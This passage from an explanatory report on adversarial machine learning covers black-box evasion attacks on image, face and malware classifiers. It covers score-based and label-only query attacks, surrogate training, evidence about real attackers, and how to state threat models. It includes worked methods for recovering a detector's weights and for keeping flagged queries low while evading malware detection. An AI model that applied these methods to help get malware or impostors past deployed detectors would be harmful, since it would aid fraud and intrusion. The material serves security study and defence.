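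- **The top few scores,** often called top-k. Suya and colleagues consider this the most likely situation for an attack on a commercial service, which may have too many labels to list. The image-recognition company Clarifai, for example, returns at most 200 scores, and Face++ returned three in the eyeglasses test.
- **The label alone,** which papers call hard-label or decision-based access.

An attacker who can't query the model may still have a record of other people's inputs and the model's outputs for them, like the "samples" attacker in the 2015 taxonomy.

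The three-person face recognizer shows how useful each kind of answer is to an attacker. On the unaltered photo of A, the attacker, the scores are 5 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. Softmax turns these scores into the probabilities in the first row. The other rows show the results for two small changes to the photo.

| Photo | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Half a unit towards B | 71.5% | 26.3% | 2.2% |
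| Half a unit towards C | 78.6% | 17.5% | 3.9% |

The label is A in every row, so an attacker who sees only labels learns almost nothing from these queries. An attacker who wants to impersonate C and sees all the scores can tell that the second change raises C's probability the most. If they see only the top score, they can tell only that A's probability falls further when the photo moves towards B. That helps with dodging, because B is the nearest wrong answer, but it leads an impersonator of C in the wrong direction.

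### Recovering the toy detector

Suppose an attacker knows that the toy detector adds two weighted features and a constant, but doesn't know the weights or the constant. If the detector returns scores, the attacker can find all three with three queries. The files (3, 1), (4, 1) and (3, 2) score 3, 5 and 4. Raising x1 by 1 adds 2 to the score and raising x2 by 1 adds 1, so the weights are 2 and 1. The constant is 3 − 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = −4. The attacker now knows every parameter and can use them to calculate the best change.

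A log of old scores would work just as well. If it contains scores of −1 for (1, 1), 4 for (3, 2) and 0 for (2, 0), the attacker has three equations in three unknowns, and the only solution is again 2, 1 and −4. For a classifier this simple, a few recorded scores can be more useful to an attacker than a live connection that returns only labels.

Rounding the scores gives little protection. Suppose the detector converts its score g to a probability of malware, 1/(1 + e^(−g)), and rounds it to a whole percentage. The three queries then return 95, 99 and 98 per cent. Reversing the formula gives scores of about 2.94, 4.60 and 3.89, and therefore weights of about 1.65 and 0.95. These weights are wrong, but the cosine between the estimated gradient and the real one is 0.998, so following the estimate works almost as well for the attacker.

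With labels alone, the attacker needs the halving search described earlier for the oracle attacker. If each search runs from x1 = 0 to x1 = 3 and always queries the midpoint, the attacker can locate the boundary point (1.5, 1) to within 0.01 in nine queries and (2, 0) in nine more. These two points determine the line. The attacker still can't distinguish this detector from one with the score 4·x1 + 2·x2 − 8, which gives the same labels, but doesn't need to distinguish them to evade detection.

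### Estimating gradients from scores

A neural network's gradient changes from input to input, so an attacker has to keep estimating it. The obvious method, described above, is to change one feature by a small amount h, divide the change in the score by h, and repeat for every feature. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 numbers, so each gradient would take 268,204 queries.

Most later attacks change all the features at once in a random direction u. They calculate

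u × (g(x + h·u) − g(x))/h

for several directions and average the results. On the toy detector, moving from (3, 1) by (1, 1) raises the score by 3, and moving by (1, −1) raises it by 1. Multiplying each direction by its rise and averaging gives (3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1))/2 = (2, 1), the exact gradient. The attacker could also have stopped after the first direction and followed (1, 1), which makes the path to the boundary only about 5 per cent longer. With an image, a rough estimate from a few dozen queries is usually a better bargain than an exact one from hundreds of thousands.

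An attacker can also work without a gradient. The Square Attack changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the changes that improve the score. Suya and colleagues describe efficient random searches like this as the best known attacks when the attacker sees all the scores and the size of the change has a fixed limit. In their dodging tests on an image classifier, the Square Attack fooled the target on about 35 per cent of images with its first query, before it had received any feedback. If an attack succeeded on 40 per cent of images after 1,000 queries, most of that success could therefore come from images that are easy to fool rather than from the additional queries.

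### Following the boundary with labels

An attacker who sees only labels usually starts from an input that already gets a label the attacker wants. For dodging, this can be noise or any other picture. For impersonation, it has to be an input the classifier already assigns to the chosen class, such as a photo of the person being impersonated. A binary search between this input and the original image finds a point on the decision boundary, and the attack then moves along the boundary to get closer to the original.

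The early Boundary Attack took random steps, keeping a step only if the model's answer stayed wrong and the step brought the input closer to the original. HopSkipJump, from 2020, needs fewer queries. It submits many slightly altered copies of a point on the boundary, checks which side each copy falls on, and uses the results to estimate the boundary's orientation there.

Another group of attacks searches over directions from the original input x. For a direction θ, let f(θ) be the distance at which the label first becomes wrong:

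f(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the classifier errs on x + λ·θ/‖θ‖.

The attacker looks for the direction θ that minimizes f. Measuring f takes many queries because it requires a binary search, but checking whether a new direction is better than the current one takes only one. On the toy detector, suppose the attacker starts at (3, 1) and reduces x1 alone, so that f is 1.5. To test the direction (−2, −1), the attacker moves 1.5 units that way, to about (1.66, 0.33). The detector accepts this file, so the boundary must be nearer in the new direction. The same test for (−2, 1) leads to about (1.66, 1.67), which the detector flags, so the attacker rejects that direction.

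An attack called Sign-OPT combines many of these yes-or-no tests into an estimate of the gradient of f. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, give a formula for its quality when the test directions are at right angles to each other. With q tests in d dimensions, the average squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

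(2(q − 1)/π + 1)/d.

For 200 tests on a 299-by-299 colour image, the cosine is only about 0.02. If the attacker draws the directions from a coarser grid of 56 by 56 pixels, d falls from 268,203 to 9,408 and the cosine rises to about 0.12. The estimate then covers only the part of the gradient that a coarse pattern can represent, but the trade-off is often worthwhile.

RayS, designed for L∞ limits, simplifies the search further by moving every feature the same distance and choosing only whether each goes up or down. The toy detector has two features, so there are four possible patterns, and lowering both features reaches the boundary at the shortest distance, 1. An image has far too many patterns to try them all, so RayS reverses the direction of change for large blocks of pixels first, then for smaller and smaller ones.

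### Training a surrogate on the target's labels

All these methods spend their queries on one input at a time. An attacker can instead use the target's answers to train a surrogate and then attack as many inputs as they like without further queries. Papernot and colleagues tested this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, using labels alone:

1. Collect a small set of inputs of the right kind, such as ten examples of each digit.
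2. Choose an architecture that suits the task.
3. Submit the inputs to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the surrogate on these pairs.
5. Make a new input from each old one, add the new inputs to the set and return to step 3.

The fifth step, called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, decides where the queries go. If the target gave input x the label y, the new input is

x_new = x + λ·sign(∇F_y(x)),

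where F_y is the surrogate's score for y and λ is the step size, 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This changes the input in the direction to which the surrogate is most sensitive, and the target's label then confirms or corrects the surrogate there. The researchers also tried random noise as training input, but the surrogates failed to learn from it.

For the main test, the researchers uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits to MetaMind, which automatically trained a network on them and returned only labels. The network was about 95 per cent accurate. The researchers then trained a surrogate over six rounds, starting with 150 other digits. The surrogate was 81 per cent accurate, but MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24 per cent of the adversarial examples made with it. The network misclassified examples from a surrogate that started with 100 hand-drawn digits nearly as often, although that surrogate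 was only 67 per cent accurate, so a surrogate evidently doesn't have to be a good classifier for the attack to work.

The set of inputs doubles with each round, so n starting inputs and ρ rounds take n × 2^ρ queries. This is 6,400 queries for the hand-drawn digits and 9,600 for the other set. Another version slows this growth by extending only a random sample of the inputs after the first few rounds and periodically reversing the step. The researchers used it against digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, with both neural networks and logistic regression as surrogates. The table shows how often the targets misclassified the altered digits.

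| Queries | Amazon, neural surrogate | Amazon, logistic surrogate | Google, neural surrogate | Google, logistic surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000 (sampled version) | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Each surrogate produced attacks on 10,000 digit images, so 2,000 queries is one query for every five altered images. Every method that searches for an attack on each image separately needs far more queries per image.

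These targets were easy, though. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was a logistic regression, about the simplest kind of classifier to imitate. The attacks in the table aimed only at dodging, and they moved pixels by up to 30 per cent of their range, which leaves a digit readable but is clearly visible. Changes of the same size succeeded 64 to 69 per cent of the time against a network that recognized 43 kinds of traffic sign. Two of the three surrogates for that network started from 1,000 images, which means 64,000 queries by the same formula.

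Although the attack is called "black-box", the attacker also knew the task, the possible labels and the input format, had a few realistic examples, and could submit any grid of pixels. Someone attacking a malware detector may not know which features it uses and has to submit working files.

Suya and colleagues report that this kind of surrogate training fails on complex image-classification tasks. More recent methods for copying a model without any of its data can need millions of queries. DisGUIDE, for example, uses at least 4 million to copy a classifier of CIFAR-10's small photographs.

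An attacker can get around a defence that hides a classifier's gradients by training a surrogate on the classifier's labels. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit network on adversarial examples with changes of 0.15 and then attacked it with changes of 0.3. A one-step attack succeeded 10 per cent of the time when it used the network's own gradient and 39 per cent of the time when it used a surrogate's. Training the network on changes of 0.3 instead cut the surrogate attack's success rate to about 1 per cent, so the improvement came from better training rather than from hiding the gradient.

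### A map of 164 attacks

Suya and colleagues classified the 164 attacks in their survey, which covers work up to 2023, along four dimensions to find out which combinations of access and data researchers had studied.

| Dimension | Levels, from least to most |
|---|---|
| Queries before the final attempt | None; some |
| Feedback | Label; top-k scores; all scores |
| Quality of the attacker's data | No overlap with the target's; partial overlap; same distribution |
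| Quantity of the attacker's data | Too little to train a useful model; enough |

Feedback matters only to an attacker who can make queries, which leaves 24 combinations. Half of them contained no attacks. The only attack designed for top-k scores, by Ilyas and colleagues, assumed an attacker with no data, so the other five top-k combinations were empty.

The taxonomy distinguishes cases that the term "black-box" groups together, but it doesn't record whether the attacker knows the architecture. It also has no obvious category for a log of the target's past answers, because it includes feedback only with queries. Like the 2015 grid, it assumes the attacker knows the features.

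Sorting the attacks this way exposed some unfair comparisons. One paper presented ODS-RGF, an attack that uses four surrogate models, as an improvement on the Square Attack, which uses none. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same surrogates in the simplest way they could. They first tried examples made on the surrogates, then ran the Square Attack only on the images where those examples failed.

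| Attack | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Surrogates first, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

The newer method had halved the number of queries, but most of the benefit available from the surrogates was still unused.

### When more information didn't help

An attacker who sees the top-k scores also sees the top label, so the best attack using those scores can't be worse than the best attack using only the label. Even so, some published label-only attacks did better than published attacks that used top-k scores.

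Suya and colleagues tested impersonation of a chosen class with up to 100,000 queries against a target that returned its top label and that label's score. They adapted the Square Attack to use this score, and it clearly beat the existing top-k attack as the number of queries grew. But SignFlip, an attack that uses only the label, did better than both over most of the query range. The ranking may depend on the query limit, since Suya and colleagues also give a success rate of 20 per cent for the best label-only attack at 10,000 queries and over 30 per cent for the adapted attack. When the target returned the scores for all classes, success at 10,000 queries was nearly perfect.

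A score-based impersonation attack uses the target class's score as a guide. If the classifier returns only the top score, the attacker can't see the target class's score until that class ranks first. The attacker therefore starts with an image of the target class and gradually changes it towards the original image, keeping the target class ranked first throughout. At each stage, the attacker must choose between raising the target class's score, which makes the next step safer, and moving closer to the original, which lowers the score.

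The earlier top-k attack used a fixed threshold to decide when to move, which made the Square Attack even less effective. Suya and colleagues had to design a threshold that halves after ten failed attempts in a row. SignFlip avoids this problem because it checks only whether the label is still right.

So the result reflects a lack of good methods, and an owner shouldn't conclude that showing the top score is safer than hiding it. In dodging, by contrast, the true class stays on top until the attack succeeds, so the attacker can always see its score and use ordinary score-based attacks unchanged.

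### Query costs in 2025 and 2026

Label-only attacks now need far fewer queries, mainly because they make better use of surrogate models. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds the surrogates' gradients to the random directions that the attack tests. Queries to the target then determine each direction's weight, so a surrogate whose gradient points the wrong way does little harm beyond wasting a few queries.

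Xu and colleagues combine this with momentum, which keeps the search moving in directions that have already helped. They compared their attacks with 13 others, including HopSkipJump. The table gives the average L2 size of the change each attack needed to fool the image classifier Inception-v4 after a given number of queries. For images of this size, they count an attack as successful if the change is below about 16.4, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 3 per cent of its range.

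| Goal and attack | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging, HopSkipJump | 44.5 | 11.7 | not given |
| Dodging, momentum and coarse grid | 25.0 | 3.9 | not given |
| Dodging, momentum and two surrogates | 9.9 | 3.1 | not given |
| Impersonation, HopSkipJump | 79.0 | 33.0 | 19.5 |
| Impersonation, momentum and coarse grid | 59.2 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Impersonation, momentum and two surrogates | 43.9 | 17.2 | 12.3 |

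At 2,000 queries, surrogates more than halved the change needed for dodging. They also helped with impersonation early on, but by 10,000 queries the coarse grid worked better. This fits the earlier evidence that attacks aimed at a chosen class transfer less well.

Success also depends heavily on the target. Against CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, the momentum attack without surrogates dodged within the size limit only 30.7 per cent of the time after 10,000 queries. One surrogate raised this to between 66 and 69 per cent, and two raised it to 78.8 per cent. An owner who assumed attackers had no similar models would have greatly underestimated the risk.

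A better starting direction can also save queries. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generate one from the patterns of coarse and fine detail in the image, without querying the target. The boundary of a standard image classifier was an average L∞ distance of 0.078 away along this direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.315 to 0.518 along the starting directions of earlier attacks.

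### Query limits and detection

A service may restrict queries by charging for them, limiting how many each account can make, or closing suspicious accounts. At the other extreme, Suya and colleagues mention a model that runs inside encrypted hardware on the attacker's machine. The attacker can't read the model's parameters but can query it without limit.

The best attack depends on whether queries or computing time is scarce. Suya and colleagues tested dodging attacks that used only the model's predicted labels. An attack that chose each query by an elaborate statistical calculation beat RayS when queries were few, but RayS did much better when they measured computing time.

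An owner can also look for attacks in the sequence of queries. An attack may send thousands of nearly identical inputs, most of them close to the decision boundary. Even in the nine-query search for (1.5, 1), six of the queries are within 0.1 of the boundary. Barreno and colleagues' 2006 suggestion to watch for clusters near the boundary would apply directly. Defences that remember earlier queries are called stateful.

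Papernot and colleagues point out that attackers can spread their queries over several cooperating users. A defence that keeps a separate history for each account would miss this. A defence that compares queries across all accounts could catch it, but would have to store far more and might raise false alarms about customers who submit similar images for ordinary reasons, such as classifying consecutive frames of a video.

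Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, a stateful defence, detected none of their attacks. This shows that a well-known detector can fail completely against an attack it wasn't built for, though a detector whose designers had studied the attack might still catch it.

### When flagged queries cost more

Counting queries gives each one the same weight, but a malware author loses nothing when the detector accepts an uploaded file, while a flagged file may get the account closed or the sample sent to an analyst. In the search for (1.5, 1), the midpoint method tests x1 = 1.5 first, which the detector accepts, and the other eight queries are all flagged. A more cautious attacker could start from the accepted side and raise x1 in small steps until the detector flags a file.

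| Search for the boundary at x2 = 1 | Queries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the interval each time | 9 | 8 |
| Steps of 0.1, then steps of 0.01 from the last accepted file | 17 | 2 |
| Steps of 0.01 | 151 | 1 |

If the service closes an account after three flagged files, the fastest search uses up two accounts and part of a third, while the two-stage search needs only one. The midpoint method gets more flags than usual here by chance. In the search for (2, 0), the detector flags only four of the nine files. But efficient label-only searches tend to produce many flagged queries, because a yes-or-no answer gives the most information when both answers are about equally likely. If half the queries in a 10,000-query attack were flagged, the attacker would have to continue despite 5,000 flags.

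## What real attackers know and how to state a threat model

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far. Criminals also get past classifiers, but the documented cases mostly involve simple tricks that take few queries and don't require the model's weights or a surrogate model. Specialists disagree about whether defenders should therefore worry less about well-informed attackers.

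### The complaint about toy problems

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that most papers on defending classifiers study games unrelated to any particular security problem. In well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly, as measured by an Lp distance. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make their changes imperceptible, and couldn't find a convincing one. They propose describing attackers by what they may submit:

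| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes nobody could notice | None found |
| A given input with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Anything a person would take for a normal input | A disguise worn past security guards |
| Anything that carries the attacker's content | Spam or working malware |
| Anything at all | A face shown to a stolen phone |

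Someone streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to get past a classifier, because viewers want the stream and will tolerate a worse picture. Attackers may also have an easier option that doesn't involve machine learning. Knocking over a stop sign takes less skill than computing a pattern of stickers to put on it, and works against any classifier.

A defence against small changes may do nothing against these attackers. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier that was then the most robust available to small L∞ changes. An attacker who could change only the background, but by any amount, fooled it on every image. Another attacker, who knew nothing about the weights, architecture or training data, drew a line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six queries to fool it.

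In the simplest attack they describe, the attacker submits ordinary inputs without altering them and waits for the classifier to get one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they increase the error rate on ordinary inputs.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with the others on this point and explains why in a separate subsection. He thinks the number of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and carry them over to other models. On his view, a loss of ordinary accuracy can be worth accepting if attacks are common enough. If a defence costs c points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains b points on attacked ones, and all errors are equally bad, it pays off when the attacked share of inputs exceeds

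c/(b + c).

A defence that lowers accuracy on clean inputs by 2 points and raises it on attacks by 18 breaks even when a tenth of inputs are attacks. In a comparison that Goodfellow cites, the break-even share for one defence was 7.1 per cent. Few classifier owners know what share of their inputs are attacks, so this part of the disagreement is hard to resolve with the available evidence.

### What criminals and contestants did

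In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of how people attack deployed systems. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example in the research sense. They then examined phishing pages that had left a security company's deep-learning detector uncertain in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, attackers had used decades-old methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images. NIST reports that the study found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain samples, but the researchers' slides put the number of uncertain samples at 9,000.

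Expertise in phishing was also enough for two teams to place first and third in a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. The third-placed team was the first to submit, and the winners were the last. Apruzzese and colleagues reasonably conclude that query counts can leave out a lot of human effort.

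A criminal may get much less feedback than these contestants did. Facebook's spam detection had four layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers were meant to stop mass attacks such as repeated queries. Spammers didn't see the result instantly and might not even know that a model was involved. Services that do return answers can also be harder to attack than published figures suggest. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that papers report success rates above 95 per cent with fewer than 1,000 queries, but finds the attacks less effective against commercial cloud services and attributes the difference to common mistakes in how researchers test them.

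NIST's 2025 taxonomy describes three cases of real attackers using evasion:

| Date | What happened | What the method requires |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2020 | The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it with masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of other people | Another person's likeness, or a mask |
| 2022 | US prosecutors said a New Jersey man had used wigs and fake driving licences to get through ID.me's checks, as part of a $2.5 million fraud | A disguise and false documents |
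| July 2022 | Phishers altered images on the pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined | A rough idea of what the detector looks at |

The 80,000 figure counts attempts, not successes. MITRE, a US research organization that maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, mentions a costlier case in which an attack on a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system led to losses of over $77 million.

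Researchers have beaten commercial products with more sophisticated methods. NIST mentions attacks on Cylance's malware detector and on Proofpoint's email protection, where the attackers trained a surrogate and used what they learned from it against the real system, but says these demonstrations didn't lead to attacks in the wild. *Case Studies Page*, compiled for an earlier catalogue, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, still includes both cases among its "real world attacks". *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reserves the term for malicious attacks outside academia, and finds that many supposedly real-world cases don't qualify.

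### How much the incidents can prove

These cases are good evidence that simple methods work against deployed classifiers, so an owner who tests only gradient attacks neglects the most likely attacks. They give much less reason to think that criminals never compute gradients.

Apruzzese and colleagues examined only pages the detector was unsure about, so their sample would have missed any attack that made the detector confident a page was harmless. Biggio and colleagues' gradient attack is designed to produce this result by pushing the score as far past the boundary as the budget allows.

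A finished page or file rarely shows how someone made it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who runs much the same search as a gradient attack but picks candidate changes at random, and the two attacks could easily produce similar files. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

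A later paper that repeats a claim doesn't necessarily add evidence for it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete case of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, but it bases this on earlier work by Apruzzese and others.

Companies might also fail to notice such attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) reports that most security engineers at the organizations it interviewed couldn't detect or respond to attacks on machine-learning systems. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) concludes from a survey that these incidents are less common than ordinary security incidents. They could still be much more common than many practitioners realize, as *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) says.

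Even a complete record of past attacks would only describe what attackers did against past defences, and they may change methods when the defences change. Suppose a phisher can blur the images on a page for $1 and a fifth of the blurred pages get through, so each success costs $5. Building a surrogate would cost $2,000. Each page would still cost $1, but three-fifths would get through, which lowers the cost per success to $1.67. The surrogate would pay for itself after 600 successes, so a small operation would do better to keep blurring. If the owner then trains the detector on blurred pages and halves their success rate, blurring costs $10 per success. If the surrogate works as well as before, it now pays for itself after 240 successes, which makes the more sophisticated attack worthwhile for more criminals.

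This is a good reason to agree with *Obfuscated Gradients* that a defence has to withstand attacks nobody has developed yet. But Apruzzese and colleagues are also right that stopping only attackers with limited knowledge has some value, since those attackers are more common. The owner of such a defence just has to state that limit. Attacks that need few resources are also a sensible place to start testing because, as Gilmer and colleagues point out, a stronger attacker could use them too.

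### How internals leak

How long an attacker's knowledge will stay limited depends on how well the owner can keep the model secret. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) compared the threat models of six well-studied attacks with the experience of 271 practitioners. All six applied to some real systems, but research often gave attackers information they would rarely have. "Rarely" still leaves some exceptions, and there are several ways for an attacker to become one:

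| Route | What the attacker may get | What may remain secret |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting a model from a phone or other device | Architecture and parameters | Training data and any checks on the server |
| Downloading released weights | Architecture and parameters | Training data and any added defence |
| Identifying a public pretrained component | The model the owner started from | The results of the owner's further training |
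| Reading the owner's publications | Features, architecture or algorithm | Parameters |
| Working for the owner or a supplier | Whatever that person can open | Whatever other teams control |
| Breaking into the owner's computers | Anything stored there | Anything stored elsewhere |
| Querying the model | Enough behaviour to train a surrogate | Usually the exact parameters |

Attackers may have easier routes than querying a model, though querying gets most of the attention in research. The security specialist Schneier (2023) argues in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* that anyone who can steal a model through carefully constructed queries can steal it more easily by hacking the computer that stores it.

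An outsider can sometimes get in with very little hacking. The face-recognition company Clearview AI protected its source-code repository with a password but, according to *Case Studies Page*, had misconfigured it so that an outside researcher could register as a new user. An attacker can learn from source code how the system prepares its images and which model it loads, though this isn't the same as having the weights.

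An attacker can also combine routes. PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption* describes an exercise on a Microsoft Azure service in which a red team (testers who act as attackers) had the target model and its data. The team computed adversarial inputs offline, then used an exposed interface to check that they worked on the live system. This would get around most query limits, because the team needed the live system only to confirm the result.

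An owner should therefore ask which parts an attacker could obtain, by what route, and how soon anyone would notice. Huang, Joseph and colleagues, whom Gilmer and colleagues quote, recommend assuming that as little as possible will stay secret. They also warn that assuming the attacker knows everything may be too pessimistic, and suggest measuring how much difference each piece of information makes.

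### Attacker knowledge in NIST's taxonomy

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy is meant to standardize the field's terminology. NIST (2019) released an earlier draft in October 2019 and withdrew it in March 2023, when the first draft of the current series replaced it.

NIST now defines three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it but may be able to query the model. Gray-box covers everything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters. NIST's section on evasion defines white-box differently, requiring knowledge of only the architecture and parameters.

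| Attacker | Level under the general definitions | Level in the section on evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model and its training data | White-box | White-box |
| Has the model but not its training data | Gray-box | White-box |
| Can only submit queries | Black-box | Black-box |
| Knows the features and has similar data | Gray-box | None; the closest match is a separate section on transfer |

The difference matters because most gradient attacks involve the second attacker. Research papers disagree on what to call an attacker who has the model but not the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues quote one paper that calls this attacker white-box and another that calls almost the same attacker gray-box.

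NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical because they use interfaces available for normal use. This reasoning applies to an online image-labelling service but not to Facebook's spam filter, which returned little that an attacker could use. NIST's list of capabilities is more helpful here because it includes queries that may return labels or confidence scores.

ATLAS records attacks as a series of steps, which makes it easier to see how the attacker got their knowledge. Its entry for the Azure exercise lists the offline optimization, access to the model through the interface and the final check as separate steps. A reader who saw only the term "white-box" wouldn't know that the team could also query the model.

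### A form for stating a threat model

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to list each part of the attacker's knowledge separately. The form below also covers the attacker's goal, access and resources. Its two examples are invented systems, an unguarded door that opens for any of 200 enrolled employees and a filter that checks a company's incoming email.

| Entry | Face-recognition door | Malware filter |
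|---|---|---|
| Phase | After training; the attacker can't change the enrolled photos | After training; the filter doesn't learn from the attacker's emails |
| Goal | To be accepted as any employee | To have a malicious file labelled benign |
| Features | Knows there is a colour camera, but not how the software crops the picture | Knows the features measured from the file, but not the sender's reputation score |
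| Architecture and algorithm | Knows which public model the supplier started from | Unknown |
| Parameters | Has the public model's weights, but not the door's | Unknown |
| Training data | Has photos of ten employees from the company's website | Has 10,000 similar files from public collections |
| Feedback | Sees whether the door opens | None |
| Query budget | Three attempts, then an alarm | None before the real attack |
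| Permitted changes | Anything worn or held in front of the face | Any edit that leaves the malware working, up to 10 MB |
| Knowledge of the defence | Knows the door checks for a live face, but not how | Knows only what the supplier advertises |
| Cost | Two weeks' work and $1,000 | One day's work |

The phase belongs at the top of the form because it determines which kind of attack the rest describes. Even specialists can confuse the phases. NIST's 2025 edition lists Kearns and Li's theorem among the early examples of evasion, although the theorem is about corrupted training data.

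Cost is the part of a threat model that researchers most often leave out. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. *SpacePhish* (2022) argues that real attackers try to evade a detector only if they expect to profit, so the detector's owner needs at least a rough estimate of what an attack costs and what success is worth to the attacker.

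To test the door, the owner could have someone train surrogates from the public model, design accessories using the ten website photos, and wear them in front of the real camera. The owner should report how often that person gets in within three attempts. Strangers without accessories should try too, because some may match one of the 200 employees by chance.

To test the filter, the owner could give someone the 10,000 files, the list of file features and one day to prepare working malware. The owner then runs each malware file through the filter once, with a realistic reputation score for an unknown sender. The tester should include simple edits, such as repackaging the file, as well as attacks computed on a surrogate model.

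### Changing one entry

A single change to the form can make these tests inadequate:

| Changed entry | Test the owner now needs |
|---|---|
| Door: the goal is to be accepted as the finance director | Attacks on that person's record alone; matches with other employees count as failures |
| Door: a guard watches the entrance | Disguises that have to fool the guard as well as the camera |
| Door: there is no limit on attempts | Repeated attempts, with small variations between them |
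| Door: the final weights leak | A white-box attack that also takes account of the live-face check |
| Filter: the attacker can buy a copy that shows labels | Label-only attacks with no limit on queries and no penalty for flagged files |
| Filter: it retrains on files that users mark as safe | A poisoning test |
| Filter: the attacker can only add content to the file | The original test without edits that remove or rewrite anything |

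If an accessory has a 5 per cent chance of working on each attempt, independently of the others, three attempts give the attacker a 14 per cent chance of getting in, and 100 attempts give more than 99 per cent. A test that allowed only three attempts would badly understate the risk for a door that allows any number.

With a guard present, printed eyeglasses may no longer be the attacker's best choice. Gilmer and colleagues think an intruder would prefer a high-quality prosthetic disguise that fools the guard too. They also suggest having the guard compare the visitor with the photo the system matched, which would improve security without changing the classifier.

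A real intruder may also go beyond the limits in the first column. MITRE's red team carried out a physical impersonation attack on a commercial face-identification service, and PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* lists finding valid accounts and running code through the service's interface among the steps. If an account on the office door's system let intruders enrol their own faces, they could walk in without a disguise. The phase entry would then be wrong, because changing the enrolled photos is poisoning, and tests with printed glasses would not reveal the problem.
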